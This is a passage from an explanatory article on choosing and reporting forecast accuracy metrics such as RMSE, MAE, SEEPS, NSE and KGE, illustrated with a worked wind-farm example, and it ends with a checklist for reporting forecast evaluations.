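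Gneiting's simulation shows what can go wrong without one. It generates 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. The values cannot be negative and are usually small but occasionally very large. A "statistician" knows how the values arise and forecasts each day's true mean. A "pessimist" forecasts 0.05 every day.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician, forecasting the mean | 5.07 | 0.97 |
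| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 |
| Statistician, forecasting the median | – | 0.86 |

The pessimist uses no information about the day ahead but has a slightly lower MAE than the statistician, who forecasts the mean. The median minimizes expected MAE, and the pessimist's number happens to lie closer to the median than the mean does. When the statistician forecasts the median instead, which is 0.455 times the mean here, the statistician has the lower MAE.

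Squared error and absolute error each belong to a family of scores, suited to the mean and the median respectively, and Gneiting describes both families in full. The Huber loss is a compromise that squares small errors but grows only in proportion to the size of large ones. It suits a different summary, which *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) derives. For the wind farm's evenings, the best forecast under this loss is 6.7 if the switch from squared to proportional growth comes at an error of 10 points and 13.3 if it comes at 20, though few users would ask for either number.

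### The debate over RMSE and MAE

Earth scientists have mostly argued about how best to describe the errors of a finished forecast, which is a different question. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, argue that RMSE is a misleading measure of average error because it depends on how much the errors vary in size and on the square root of their number, as well as on their average size.

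RMSE² equals MAE² plus the variance of the absolute errors, so for a given MAE, RMSE rises as the errors become more uneven. Brassington (2017), in *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*, uses this identity to explain why a few outliers affect RMSE more than MAE. The identity gives 600 = 576 + 24 for the forecast of 20 and 1,000 = 400 + 600 for the forecast of 0. The forecast of 0 has the smaller average error, but each of its errors is either zero or 50 per cent of capacity, which is 125 MW at a 250 MW farm. An operator who can absorb small errors cheaply but not large ones has good reason to want a score that includes this unevenness.

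The point about the number of errors is weaker. If the eight hours' total absolute error of 80 points all fell in one hour, the RMSE would reach its maximum of 28.3, which is √8 times the MAE of 10. That maximum rises with the number of cases, but the RMSE itself need not. Repeating the original eight hours ten times leaves it at 11.18.

Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, traces the dispute back more than 200 years and considers it a false choice. Neither metric is inherently better, and the choice should depend on the distribution of the errors. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the model with the lowest RMSE makes the observations most probable, because the logarithm of their probability falls as the sum of squared errors rises. If the errors instead follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails,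 the logarithm falls with the sum of absolute errors, so the best model by this standard is the one with the lowest MAE. Daily rainfall is often roughly exponential, so Hodson expects errors in forecasting it to be closer to Laplace.

Hodson's argument leads to a rough test. If the width of each distribution is fitted to the errors, the normal distribution fits better than the Laplace when the RMSE is less than about 1.32 times the MAE, and worse when it is more. The wind farm's ratio is 1.12, and the normal distribution makes its eight errors about 3.7 times as probable as the Laplace does, which is weak evidence for the normal.

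This approach is difficult to use before the forecaster has chosen a summary, because the errors depend on the forecast. On the similar evenings, a forecast of 20 has an RMSE only 1.02 times its MAE, which suggests the normal distribution and therefore RMSE. A forecast of 0 has a ratio of 1.58, which suggests the Laplace distribution and therefore MAE. In both cases, the errors lead the forecaster to choose the score on which that forecast already does better.

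Neither distribution describes outcomes that are either 0 or 50, and Hodson recommends other methods for such cases. For example, forecasters of streams that sometimes run dry can use a zero-inflated distribution, which models the chance of no flow separately from the amount when there is some. The resulting likelihood can rank two models, but it has no units, so it does not show how large a typical error is.

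#### Outliers

MAE is also less sensitive than RMSE to bad data. If a faulty meter recorded 100 instead of 0 in hour 1 at the wind farm, the error for that hour would change from +5 to −95. The MAE would rise from 10 to 21.25, and the RMSE from 11.18 to 35.36. Brassington therefore prefers MAE for real-time checks, when some observations are likely to be wrong, but accepts that RMSE may be better for large, quality-controlled records where big errors matter.

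Brassington also notes that when errors are normal, MAE varies less from sample to sample than RMSE, but it varies more relative to its own size. With 100 independent cases, the relative sampling error is about 7.6 per cent for MAE and 7.1 per cent for RMSE. Ronald Fisher showed in 1920 that squared errors were better in theory for normal errors. According to Hodson, Fisher let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute errors often worked better in practice, because real observations usually include some outliers.

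Chai and Draxler, who defended RMSE in 2014, suggested discarding outliers. This is reasonable when a broken meter caused them but dangerous for a skewed quantity, because the largest values in a river record are often real floods.

#### Scaling does not change the target

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, propose a scaled absolute error as the standard measure for comparing forecasts across many series. They divide a forecast's MAE by the MAE, on the earlier data, of a forecast that repeats the previous observation. Unlike a percentage error, the scaled error does not become infinite when one observation is zero. But dividing by a fixed number does not change which forecast scores lowest, so for a stream that is dry on most days, with nothing to show which days will be wet, a forecast of no flow still has the lowest scaled error.

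### Why squared error favours smooth forecasts

A forecast of the mean is often a value that never occurs, such as 50 per cent cloud for a sky that is always either clear or overcast. On a map, averaging over possible outcomes smooths the forecast.

Suppose a storm will drop 50 mm of rain on one of five neighbouring grid boxes, each equally likely to be hit. A forecaster could forecast 50 mm in one box, 10 mm in each of the five, or no rain.

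| Forecast | Bias | Expected MSE | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mm in one guessed box | 0 | 800 | 28.3 | 16 |
| 10 mm in every box | 0 | 400 | 20.0 | 16 |
| No rain | −10 | 500 | 22.4 | 10 |

The realistic storm has the highest RMSE because it is in the wrong box four times out of five. Each misplaced storm counts as two large errors, one where rain was forecast but did not fall and one where it fell but was not forecast. Even forecasting no storm scores better. *Performance Evaluation of the WeatherEx Forecasting System (WFS) for Extreme Monsoon Rainfall* (2026) describes the same penalty for heavy rain over the Indian state of Kerala, where a realistic core of rain displaced by a few grid cells can produce a large error at each station. It recommends that future evaluations compare neighbourhoods instead of single points.

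Suppose a forecast is drawn at random from the possible outcomes, independently of what actually happens. It looks exactly like real weather, but its MSE is twice the variance of those outcomes, while forecasting their mean gives an MSE equal to the variance. The realistic forecast therefore has an RMSE 1.41 times that of the smooth mean forecast, however skewed the quantity.

MAE does not solve the problem. It favours the forecast of no rain, which is also smooth and has a large negative bias.

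Weather centres deliberately make smooth forecasts when they average an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. Rasp and colleagues included the average of ECMWF's 50 ensemble forecasts in WeatherBench 2, although they say it is not a realistic forecast. It had a lower RMSE than ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast at longer lead times, and a lower RMSE than the single-forecast AI models after three to six days.

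*Investigating the use of terrain-following coordinates in AI-driven precipitation forecasts* (2025) omits both MSE and mean bias on the grounds that they favour "blurry" forecasts and might give AI models an unfair advantage. The objection is sound for MSE but not for bias, which neither rewards nor penalises blurring. In the table, bias is zero for both the blurred rain and the realistic storm.

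### SEEPS: scoring rainfall by class

ECMWF and WMO use a different score, the Stable Equitable Error in Probability Space (SEEPS), for routine checks of single-valued rainfall forecasts. Rodwell, Richardson and Hewson designed it to cope with many dry days and a few extreme ones (*A New Equitable Score Suitable for Verifying Precipitation in NWP*, 2010).

The score sorts each day's forecast and observation into three classes. A day is dry if it has 0.2 mm of rain or less. The other days are split at a local threshold so that, in the climate of that place and month, light rain is twice as common as heavy rain. A forecast in the right class has no penalty, and a forecast in the wrong class has a penalty that depends on how common each class is. Where half of all days are dry, the penalties are:

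| | Observed dry | Observed light | Observed heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast dry | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Forecast light | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Forecast heavy | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

SEEPS is "equitable", meaning that every constant forecast has the same expected score, here 1. Always forecasting dry weather, for example, is penalized 1 on the one-third of days with light rain and 4 on the one-sixth with heavy rain, and 1/3 + 4/6 = 1. A forecaster therefore gains nothing by always predicting the most common class, whereas always predicting zero did help under MAE.

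One extreme storm cannot dominate the score, because SEEPS ignores differences in amount within a class. But if heavy rain starts at 6 mm, a forecast of 7 mm on a day with 80 mm gets no penalty. The penalties also grow very large in dry places. Where 95 per cent of days are dry, the penalty for forecasting dry weather on a day of heavy rain would be 40. Rasp and colleagues leave out places where more than 85 per cent or fewer than 10 per cent of days are dry, as Rodwell and colleagues suggested.

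Ben-Bouallègue, Prieto-Nemesio and colleagues (2025), in *SEEPS4ALL*, used the score to compare AIFS with ECMWF's conventional model at European weather stations in summer 2024. AIFS did better at every lead time up to ten days, so its advantage is probably not just a result of RMSE favouring smooth fields.

#### What SEEPS asks a forecaster to do

SEEPS also has a best forecast, and it depends on the local climate as well as on the weather. Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, give an example in which the chances are 40 per cent dry, 50 per cent light and 10 per cent heavy. The expected penalties are:

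| Share of dry days in the local climate | Forecast dry | Forecast light | Forecast heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.64 | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 80% | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Given the same chances, the best forecast under SEEPS is dry in the wet climate, light in the middle one and heavy in the dry one. Taggart and Loveday also imagined one weather system crossing nine places, with mean rainfall of 2.9 mm at each. The best forecast was more than about 6 mm where rain falls on 40 per cent of days or fewer, and below 0.2 mm where it falls on 70 per cent or more. A model could therefore improve its score by producing too much rain in deserts and too little in rainforests.

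Rodwell and colleagues argued that an equitable score encourages forecasts that vary as much as the weather does. Taggart and Loveday tested this idea with an invented quantity that has a standard deviation of 3. When only a fifth of its variance was predictable, forecasts of the mean, which are best under squared error, had a standard deviation of 1.3. Forecasts that were best under equitable continuous scores from the same family as SEEPS had a standard deviation of 12.7, about four times that of the quantity itself.

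### Choosing the summary before the score

Taggart and Loveday recommend deciding what kind of forecast is useful and then choosing a score to suit it. For rainfall they make a case for the mean, partly because the means for separate areas add up to the mean of the total. In the storm example, the five boxes each have a mean of 10 mm, which gives the 50 mm that will certainly fall, whereas their medians are all 0 and add up to 0. A river authority that needs the total rainfall over a catchment, or a grid operator adding up the output of dozens of wind farms, should therefore ask for the mean and score it with MSE or RMSE.

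If the smoothness of such forecasts is a problem, Taggart and Loveday suggest a score that uses the SEEPS classes but suits forecasts of the mean. It penalizes a forecast only when the forecast and the observation fall on opposite sides of a threshold, and the penalty grows with the observation's distance from that threshold. All forecasts in the same class as the mean score equally well, so a model gains nothing by smoothing its rainfall within the class.

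MAE is the right score for a user who wants the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. The earlier study of Belgian offshore wind farms used the median as its point forecast, which puts that forecast at a disadvantage on RMSE against any model trained to forecast the mean.

Neither RMSE nor mean absolute error suits some users. Suppose that on the similar evenings each unit of output above the forecast costs the operator twice as much as each unit below it. The average cost is 40 for a forecast of 0, 36 for a forecast of 20 and 30 for a forecast of 50. The best forecast is now 50, a higher percentile of the same distribution.

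Gneiting concludes that the evaluator must, in advance, either name the summary to report or announce the score, so that the forecaster can work out which summary suits it. Asking for "a forecast" and choosing the metric afterwards partly tests whether the forecaster guessed the evaluator's choice. A forecaster who supplies the whole distribution does not have to guess. The evaluator can then use its mean, 20, for the RMSE and its median, 0, for the MAE, which gives the forecaster the best possible result on both, an RMSE of 24.5 and an MAE of 20.

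## Which metrics are reported together, and what does each add?

Most evaluations report RMSE with one or two other scores, which vary by field. Weather centres add the mean error and a correlation, and solar forecasters add the skill over persistence. Hydrologists often leave out RMSE and report the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), their name for R², or the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE). Some of these scores add information to RMSE, and others only rescale it.

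### Weather forecasts

The WMO rules, as ECMWF sets them out, make the mean error and the RMSE mandatory for most quantities. Centres that compare forecasts with an analysis must also calculate the anomaly correlation. For sea-level pressure they add the S1 score, and for wind they calculate the RMSE of the wind vector and the mean error of the speed. MAE is not mandatory and appears in a separate group, with the typical size of the forecast and analysed anomalies and the standard deviations of the two fields.

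S1 measures errors in pressure differences between neighbouring grid points, which matter because they drive the wind. It is 100 times the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the larger of the forecast and analysed differences for each pair, ignoring sign. If the pressure rises by 4 hectopascals between two points and the forecast rise is 6, S1 for that pair is 100 × 2/6 = 33. A forecast that is 5 hectopascals too high everywhere has a perfect S1 of 0, so the mean error is needed to detect the bias.

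The anomaly correlation has two versions. ECMWF's formula first subtracts the average anomaly over the whole map, and Rasp and colleagues' formula in WeatherBench 2 does not. Suppose the temperature was 1 degree above normal in one place and 1 degree below normal in another, and the forecast was 2 degrees too warm in both. The forecast anomalies are +3 and +1. ECMWF's formula gives a correlation of 1, and the WeatherBench 2 formula gives 0.45. With ECMWF's version, a reader needs the mean error to notice that the forecast was too warm.

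Rasp and colleagues quote an ECMWF rule that a forecast stops being useful for placing large weather systems when its anomaly correlation drops below 0.6. If a forecast is unbiased and varies as much as the weather does, R² = 2r − 1, so a correlation of 0.6 gives an R² of 0.2. At that threshold, the forecast still has 20 per cent less squared error than the climatological average.

The headline scores of WeatherBench 2 cover eight quantities, including humidity, wind speed and rainfall. For single-valued forecasts, the headline score is RMSE for every quantity except rainfall, which uses SEEPS. Bias and anomaly correlation are available but are not headline scores. Rasp and colleagues accept that no set of metrics can fully describe a good forecast, and note that ECMWF also collects comments from its own experts and from users.

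For probabilistic forecasts, the headline score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for all eight quantities. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution and o is the observation, then

CRPS = average of |X − o| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

A lower continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is better. For a single-valued forecast, the CRPS equals the mean absolute error (MAE), so the two can be compared directly. On evenings with a 60 per cent chance of no output and a 40 per cent chance of an output of 50, forecasting those probabilities gives an average CRPS of 12. The best single-valued forecast, the median of 0, has an MAE of 20. Reporting both scores shows how much a user gains from the probabilities.

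### Solar and wind power

Solar forecasters use at least 18 metrics and have never agreed on a standard set. The review *What drives the accuracy of PV output forecasts?* gives nine formulas for the three most popular, RMSE, MAE and MAPE, because some authors divide by average output, others divide by capacity, and others rescale the data before calculating errors. The review considers MAE and MAPE better for long-term planning. It considers RMSE better for short-term forecasts because squaring makes it sensitive to ramps, which are sudden changes in output. For wind power, Yan and Li recommend reporting MAE and RMSE with mean bias, which shows whether forecasts are too high or too low on average.

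The SolarBench results weaken the case for using RMSE to judge ramp forecasts. Nie and colleagues report RMSE, RMSE divided by the root mean square of the observations, and skill, defined as one minus the ratio of the model's RMSE to that of persistence. At one site and lead time, these three scores always rank models in the same order, because the divisors are the same for every model. Nie and colleagues therefore added ramp recall, the share of observed ramps that a model predicted.

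A ramp is a change of more than 0.1 in the clear-sky index within five minutes. A forecast catches it only if the predicted change is also above 0.1, in the same direction and within 30 per cent of the actual size. The image-based models had a median skill of about 10 to 20 per cent over persistence but often caught fewer than 5 per cent of ramps. Persistence generally caught more because it carries recent fluctuations forward, although it doesn't anticipate them. The image-based models had reduced their RMSE by forecasting smooth, intermediate values.

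The wind-farm forecasts can be scored in the same way. If a ramp is a change of more than 15 points from one hour to the next, the observed ramps are +45, +40 and −20. The forecast changes were +55, +10 and −20, so the forecaster caught two of the three. Recall ignores false alarms, so a forecast with a dozen extra ramps that never happened could have the same recall. Reporting RMSE as well would reveal those errors.

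Skill over persistence also depends on how persistence is defined. In the review, the persistence forecast is the output at the same time on the previous day. Nie and colleagues instead assume that the clear-sky index will not change. For forecasts ten minutes ahead, the previous day's output is usually a much weaker reference, so the same forecast would appear more skilful against it.

### River flow and the Kling–Gupta efficiency

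Moriasi and colleagues recommended three statistics for river models: the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), the percent bias, and the RMSE divided by the standard deviation of the observations. The first and third give the same information, because NSE is one minus the square of that ratio. For the wind farm, the ratio is 0.28 and NSE is 1 − 0.28² = 0.92. The percent bias adds information, provided the order of subtraction is given.

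Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, proposed the Kling–Gupta efficiency after finding two faults in calibrating models on NSE. First, NSE is highest when the simulated flow varies less than the real flow, which also follows from Murphy's formula. Second, NSE measures bias relative to the standard deviation of the flow, so a large error in the total volume of water hardly lowers the score for a river whose flow varies widely.

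The Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE) replaces the single sum with three separate comparisons, each with an ideal value of 1: the correlation r, the variability ratio s_f/s_o and the bias ratio f̄/ō. KGE is one minus the straight-line distance between these three values and the ideal point (1, 1, 1).

The squared error has a matching split:

MSE = 2·s_f·s_o·(1 − r) + (s_f − s_o)² + bias²

For the wind farm, KGE is 0.82, and the two splits attribute the error to different causes:

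| Part | Value | Share of the MSE | Share of the squared distance in KGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.972 | 58% | 2% |
| Variability ratio | 0.830 | 37% | 87% |
| Bias ratio | 0.941 | 5% | 10% |

A forecaster trying to improve MSE would work on getting the timing and shape right, while one trying to improve KGE would widen the range of the forecasts. Gupta and colleagues presented KGE to show what goes wrong when modellers optimize squared error, not as a better measure of performance.

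#### Why the mean scores −0.41

A forecast of the mean in every hour has an R² of 0, and many hydrologists assumed that a KGE of 0 meant the same. Knoben, Freer and Woods (2019), in *Inherent benchmark or not?*, showed that it does not. A constant forecast has no variability, so s_f/s_o is 0. Its correlation is undefined, and they set it to 0 because the forecast has no relationship with the ups and downs of the flow. The bias ratio is 1. Therefore:

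KGE = 1 − √((0 − 1)² + (0 − 1)² + (1 − 1)²) = 1 − √2 = −0.41

A model with a KGE of −0.2 therefore scores better than the mean on KGE, but its RMSE may be higher. In the wind farm's calm hours, the forecasts had a KGE of −0.16 and an R² of −1, so they scored better than the constant on KGE although their total squared error was twice the constant's. Their KGE was higher because they varied, even though their correlation with the output was zero. Random numbers with the same mean and standard deviation as the output would have a KGE of 0 and an R² of −1.

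Knoben and colleagues also tested how the two scores respond to bias, by adding a constant amount to the observed flow of three rivers. The correlation and the variability ratio are then both exactly 1, which leaves simple formulas. If B is the bias as a share of the mean flow, and CV is the standard deviation of the flow divided by its mean, then KGE = 1 − |B| and NSE = 1 − (B / CV)². Their results fit these formulas closely:

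| CV of the river | Bias as a share of mean flow | NSE | KGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 39% | −0.95 | 0.61 |
| 2.06 | 40% | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 5.00 | 97% | 0.96 | 0.03 |

One score can't be converted to the other without information about the river. In the most changeable river, the simulation has almost twice the real volume of water but still has an NSE of 0.96. That error might be acceptable for someone forecasting flood peaks but not for someone filling a reservoir.

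R² and KGE can also rank two forecasts of the same hours differently. A forecast of 5 for every calm hour and 80 for every windy hour, the averages for those hours, has an R² of 0.89 and a KGE of 0.92. The actual forecasts have a higher R², 0.92, because their errors were smaller overall, but a lower KGE, 0.82, because their range was too narrow.

Knoben and colleagues want modellers to state which benchmark they compare a model with. A skill score can then be defined as (KGE − benchmark) / (1 − benchmark), which is positive only if the model beats the benchmark. The wind farm's skill is (0.82 + 0.41) / 1.41 = 0.87 with the mean as the benchmark, but −1.19 with the calm and windy averages. Knoben and colleagues warn that such a score does not show how much room there was for improvement. A skill of 0.5 over a benchmark with a KGE of 0.99 raises KGE by only 0.005, so the benchmark's own score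 should be reported with it.

### What the choice of metric changes

Hydrologists use these scores to tune their models as well as to judge them, so the choice of score also affects the simulated flow. In *Metrics that matter*, Wagener, Knoben and colleagues (2026) tuned 47 models to eight metrics in ten river catchments with very different climates. They discarded models that could not beat simple benchmarks and compared the rest with the observed river on 15 characteristics, such as the size of high flows and the share of rainfall that reaches the river.

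The choice of metric made a clear difference to eight of the 15 characteristics, and no metric was best for all of them:

| Characteristic | Metrics that reproduced it best |
|---|---|
| High flows (95th percentile) | KGE |
| Low flows (5th percentile) | Diagnostic efficiency |
| Frequency of low flows | Diagnostic efficiency; KGE on flows raised to the power 0.2 |
| Share of rainfall that becomes river flow | Non-parametric KGE; KGE |
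| The same share within single storms | Non-parametric KGE; NSE |
| Share of flow from slow sources such as groundwater | Non-parametric KGE |
| How fast the slow flow declines | Diagnostic efficiency; non-parametric KGE |
| How abruptly flow changes | Average of yearly KGE values |

The non-parametric KGE calculates its correlation from the ranks of the flows and compares all the flows in sorted order instead of their standard deviations. The diagnostic efficiency uses relative errors along the sorted flows, which gives low flows more weight. Across all eight sensitive characteristics, the non-parametric KGE had the smallest error, and NSE on the logarithms of the flow had the largest. Hydrologists often choose logarithms for low flows, but the diagnostic efficiency did about as well as the logarithmic NSE on low flows and had smaller errors elsewhere.

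Six of the eight metrics tended to produce models that underestimated river flow. Only KGE and its non-parametric version were mostly free of this bias, probably because both compare the mean flows directly. A modeller who tunes on squared error should therefore check the bias separately, even if the score is good.

The choice of metric usually affected the size of these errors more than the structure of the model did. However, Wagener and colleagues warn that their measure of importance is sensitive to having 47 models but only eight metrics. Ten catchments is also a small sample, and several of the characteristics are closely related. Repeating the analysis on years not used for tuning gave larger errors but a similar ranking, so the results do not depend entirely on the tuning years.

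### How Nash–Sutcliffe became the standard

Wagener and colleagues also looked informally at 60 modelling studies and found that most gave little or no reason for their choice of metric. The reasons they did find included wide use of the metric and comparability with earlier studies.

NSE seems to have become standard in much the same way. According to Melsen, Puy and colleagues (2025), in *The rise of the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency in hydrology*, the score dates from 1970 and spread as computers made river models more common and hydrologists needed agreed ways to judge them. In 1990 a committee recommended NSE with two other metrics, but one of the main developers of SWAT, a widely used river model, adopted only NSE, which secured its position. Melsen and colleagues conclude that NSE dominates more because of tradition than because anyone has shown it to be technically better.

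That history does not show that NSE is a bad score. Williams wants hydrologists to abandon both NSE and KGE, but Clark and colleagues oppose this, and Koutsoyiannis (2025), in *When Are Models Useful?*, still considers NSE the best metric for judging whether a model is appropriate. NSE's long use also lets readers compare a new value with decades of old ones, though the comparison is fair only for the same river and period. Even so, the SWAT developer could have kept the other two metrics without losing anything.

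Adding more scores for river flow would not show whether a model gets the underlying processes right. *HydroTuring* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether river models obey physical laws, points out that neither NSE nor KGE checks these processes. If a model overestimates evaporation and underestimates how much water is lost underground, the two errors can cancel and still give the right river flow.

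### The Model Fidelity Metric

Some researchers would rather replace the scores than combine them. In *Introducing the Model Fidelity Metric (MFM)*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) make four main criticisms of NSE and KGE and present a new score for land surface models, which simulate quantities such as soil moisture and runoff.

- Errors in opposite directions can cancel inside the bias and variability ratios of KGE. The wind farm's bias ratio of 0.94 combines 1.5 in the calm hours with 0.91 in the windy ones.
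- Both scores become unstable when the observations hardly vary.
- Means and standard deviations describe skewed data poorly, and a few extreme values can dominate them.
- A simulated flood with the right shape that arrives slightly late gets a very poor score, as if its size were wrong too.

An analysis of 671 American catchments by Clark, Vogel and colleagues (2021) supports the point about extreme values. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of the pairs of simulated and observed flows accounted for half of the total squared error. In more than half of the catchments, the 90 per cent uncertainty range for NSE and KGE was wider than 0.1.

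The new metric measures distance from an ideal point, as KGE does, but with different parts. Its accuracy part is a generalized average error divided by the mean observation:

(average of |f − o|ᵖ)^(1/p) / |ō|

With p = 1 this is the MAE divided by the mean, which is 0.24 for the wind farm. With p = 2 it is the RMSE divided by the mean, which is 0.26. Wu and colleagues recommend p = 1 in general and p = 2 for floods. This part is adjusted by a penalty for the main time lag between the two series. The other two parts compare the distributions of the simulated and observed values. One uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the values are spread over a set of intervals, and the other measures how much the two histograms overlap.

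Wu and colleagues tested the metric on artificial series and on the American catchments. They report that it was less affected than KGE by cancelling errors and stayed stable at low variability, where NSE and KGE failed.

Its parts have their own limits, especially for bounded quantities. Dividing by the mean works well for a week when humidity stays near 90 per cent. It fails for the nearly calm week at a wind farm described earlier, where R² was −167 although the forecasts were excellent. With p = 1, the accuracy part for that week is 167, whereas a perfect forecast would score 0.

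The histogram part depends on the width of the intervals. With intervals of 20 points, the histograms of the wind farm's forecasts and observations overlap by 5 hours in 8, or 62.5 per cent. With intervals of 50 points, they overlap completely. Shuffling the forecasts among the hours would not change either figure, which is why the metric also has an accuracy part.

### Which scores repeat each other

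Five statistics determine most of the scores in common use: the mean of the forecasts, the mean of the observations, their two standard deviations and the correlation. For the wind farm these are 40, 42.5, 33.07, 39.84 and 0.972, and a reader can calculate all of the following from them:

| Score | Formula | Wind farm |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | f̄ − ō | −2.5 |
| Relative bias | (f̄ − ō) / ō | −5.9% |
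| Standard deviation of the errors | √(s_f² + s_o² − 2·r·s_f·s_o) | 10.90 |
| RMSE | √(bias² + variance of the errors) | 11.18 |
| RMSE as a share of the mean observation | RMSE / ō | 26% |
| R² (NSE) | 1 − (RMSE / s_o)² | 0.921 |
| Squared correlation | r² | 0.945 |
| KGE | Distance of the three ratios from 1 | 0.82 |

When several models forecast the same hours, the mean and standard deviation of the observations are the same for all of them, so only the other three of the five statistics can differ between models, however many scores the paper reports.

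The standard deviation of the errors can be calculated from the bias and RMSE. For example, a bias of 2.5 and an RMSE of 11.18 give a standard deviation of √(11.18² − 2.5²) = 10.90. This standard deviation is also called the "unbiased RMSE", so reporting it alongside the bias and RMSE adds no information.

R², RMSE, RMSE as a share of the mean and skill over a fixed reference rank models in the same order on a single dataset, so coming first on all four counts as one result rather than four independent confirmations. Chen shows that R² and RMSE can rank models differently when the models are tested on different data.

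Correlation adds information to bias and RMSE, but these three metrics, together with the mean and standard deviation of the observations, still leave two possible values for the standard deviation of the forecasts. For the wind farm, either 33.07 or 44.41 would fit all the other numbers. The actual value was 33.07, meaning the forecasts varied too little, whereas 44.41 would mean they varied too much. Reporting the standard deviation of the forecasts removes this ambiguity, which is a good reason for weather centres to calculate the standard deviations on WMO's list even though they are not mandatory.

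### Which pairs add information

MAE does not follow from the five statistics, and neither does skill over persistence, which depends on how the observations change from hour to hour. Three forecasts for the wind farm, all with the same RMSE and the same R², show what bias and MAE add:

| Forecast | RMSE | R² | Bias | MAE | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual forecast | 11.18 | 0.921 | −2.5 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
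| 12.9 too high in six hours, right in hours 6 and 7 | 11.18 | 0.921 | +9.7 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| 31.6 too high in hour 5, right in the other seven | 11.18 | 0.921 | +4.0 | 4.0 | 31.6 |

Reporting bias with RMSE shows how much subtracting the bias would help. Lowering every forecast in the middle row by 9.7 would halve its RMSE to 5.59, though the forecaster would have to set any negative results to zero. The same kind of correction barely improves the actual forecast, reducing its RMSE only to 10.90.

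Reporting MAE with RMSE shows how uneven the errors are. In the bottom row, the RMSE is nearly three times the MAE because all of the error comes from one hour. At a 250 MW farm, a grid operator would need about 79 MW of reserve to cover that hour, compared with 37.5 MW for the worst hour of the actual forecast.

When bias and MAE have the same size, as in the last two rows, every nonzero error has the same sign. The actual forecast has a bias of 2.5 in size and an MAE of 10, so some of its errors were positive and others negative.

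None of these numbers shows whether the hours were hard to forecast. Schaefli and Gupta (2007) point out that most measures based on squared error mean little without a reference value. They add that bias also needs context, because a 10 per cent bias may be unacceptable in a climate change study but matter less in a flood forecast.

Comparison with a strong reference forecast puts RMSE in context. Over hours 2 to 8, the forecasts have an RMSE of 11.8, compared with 24.5 for persistence, which repeats the previous hour's output. The forecasts' skill is therefore 52 per cent by the RMSE formula that Nie and colleagues use and 77 per cent by the MSE formula. If persistence had an RMSE of 12.5 at another farm, the same 11.8 would give a skill of only 6 per cent by the RMSE formula. Reporting both RMSEs is clearer than reporting skill alone, because readers can then calculate skill by either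 formula.

### A reporting list

A short evaluation can cover most of what a reader needs by stating:

- the units, and what any percentage is a percentage of
- the direction of the bias in words, with the mean forecast and the mean observation
- the pooling rule, meaning which errors the forecaster averaged before taking the square root
- the reference forecast and its error on the same cases
- the treatment of limits, including clipping and any zero, night-time or curtailed hours left out
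- the number of cases, the period and the lead time
- the uncertainty of the scores and how the forecaster estimated it

Suppose the wind farm's forecasts were issued one hour ahead and the grid operator ordered no curtailment. The filled-in report could then read:

We compared one-hour-ahead forecasts with the metered output of one 250 MW wind farm over eight consecutive hours. The forecasts averaged 40% of installed capacity and the output averaged 42.5%, so the forecasts were 2.5 percentage points too low on average. They were 2.5 points too high in the four calm hours and 7.5 points too low in the four windy ones.

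The MAE was 10.0, and the RMSE, the square root of the mean of all eight squared errors, was 11.2. The standard deviation was 33.1 for the forecasts and 39.8 for the output. Over hours 2 to 8, the RMSE was 11.8 for the forecasts and 24.5 for repeating the previous hour's output.

Every forecast was between 0 and 100, so we clipped none. We kept the hour with no output and the hour at full capacity. If the errors were independent and roughly normal, the 95 per cent range for the bias would run from 12 points too low to 7 points too high. Errors in neighbouring hours are usually similar, so the real range is probably wider. Eight hours are also too few to show a lasting bias.
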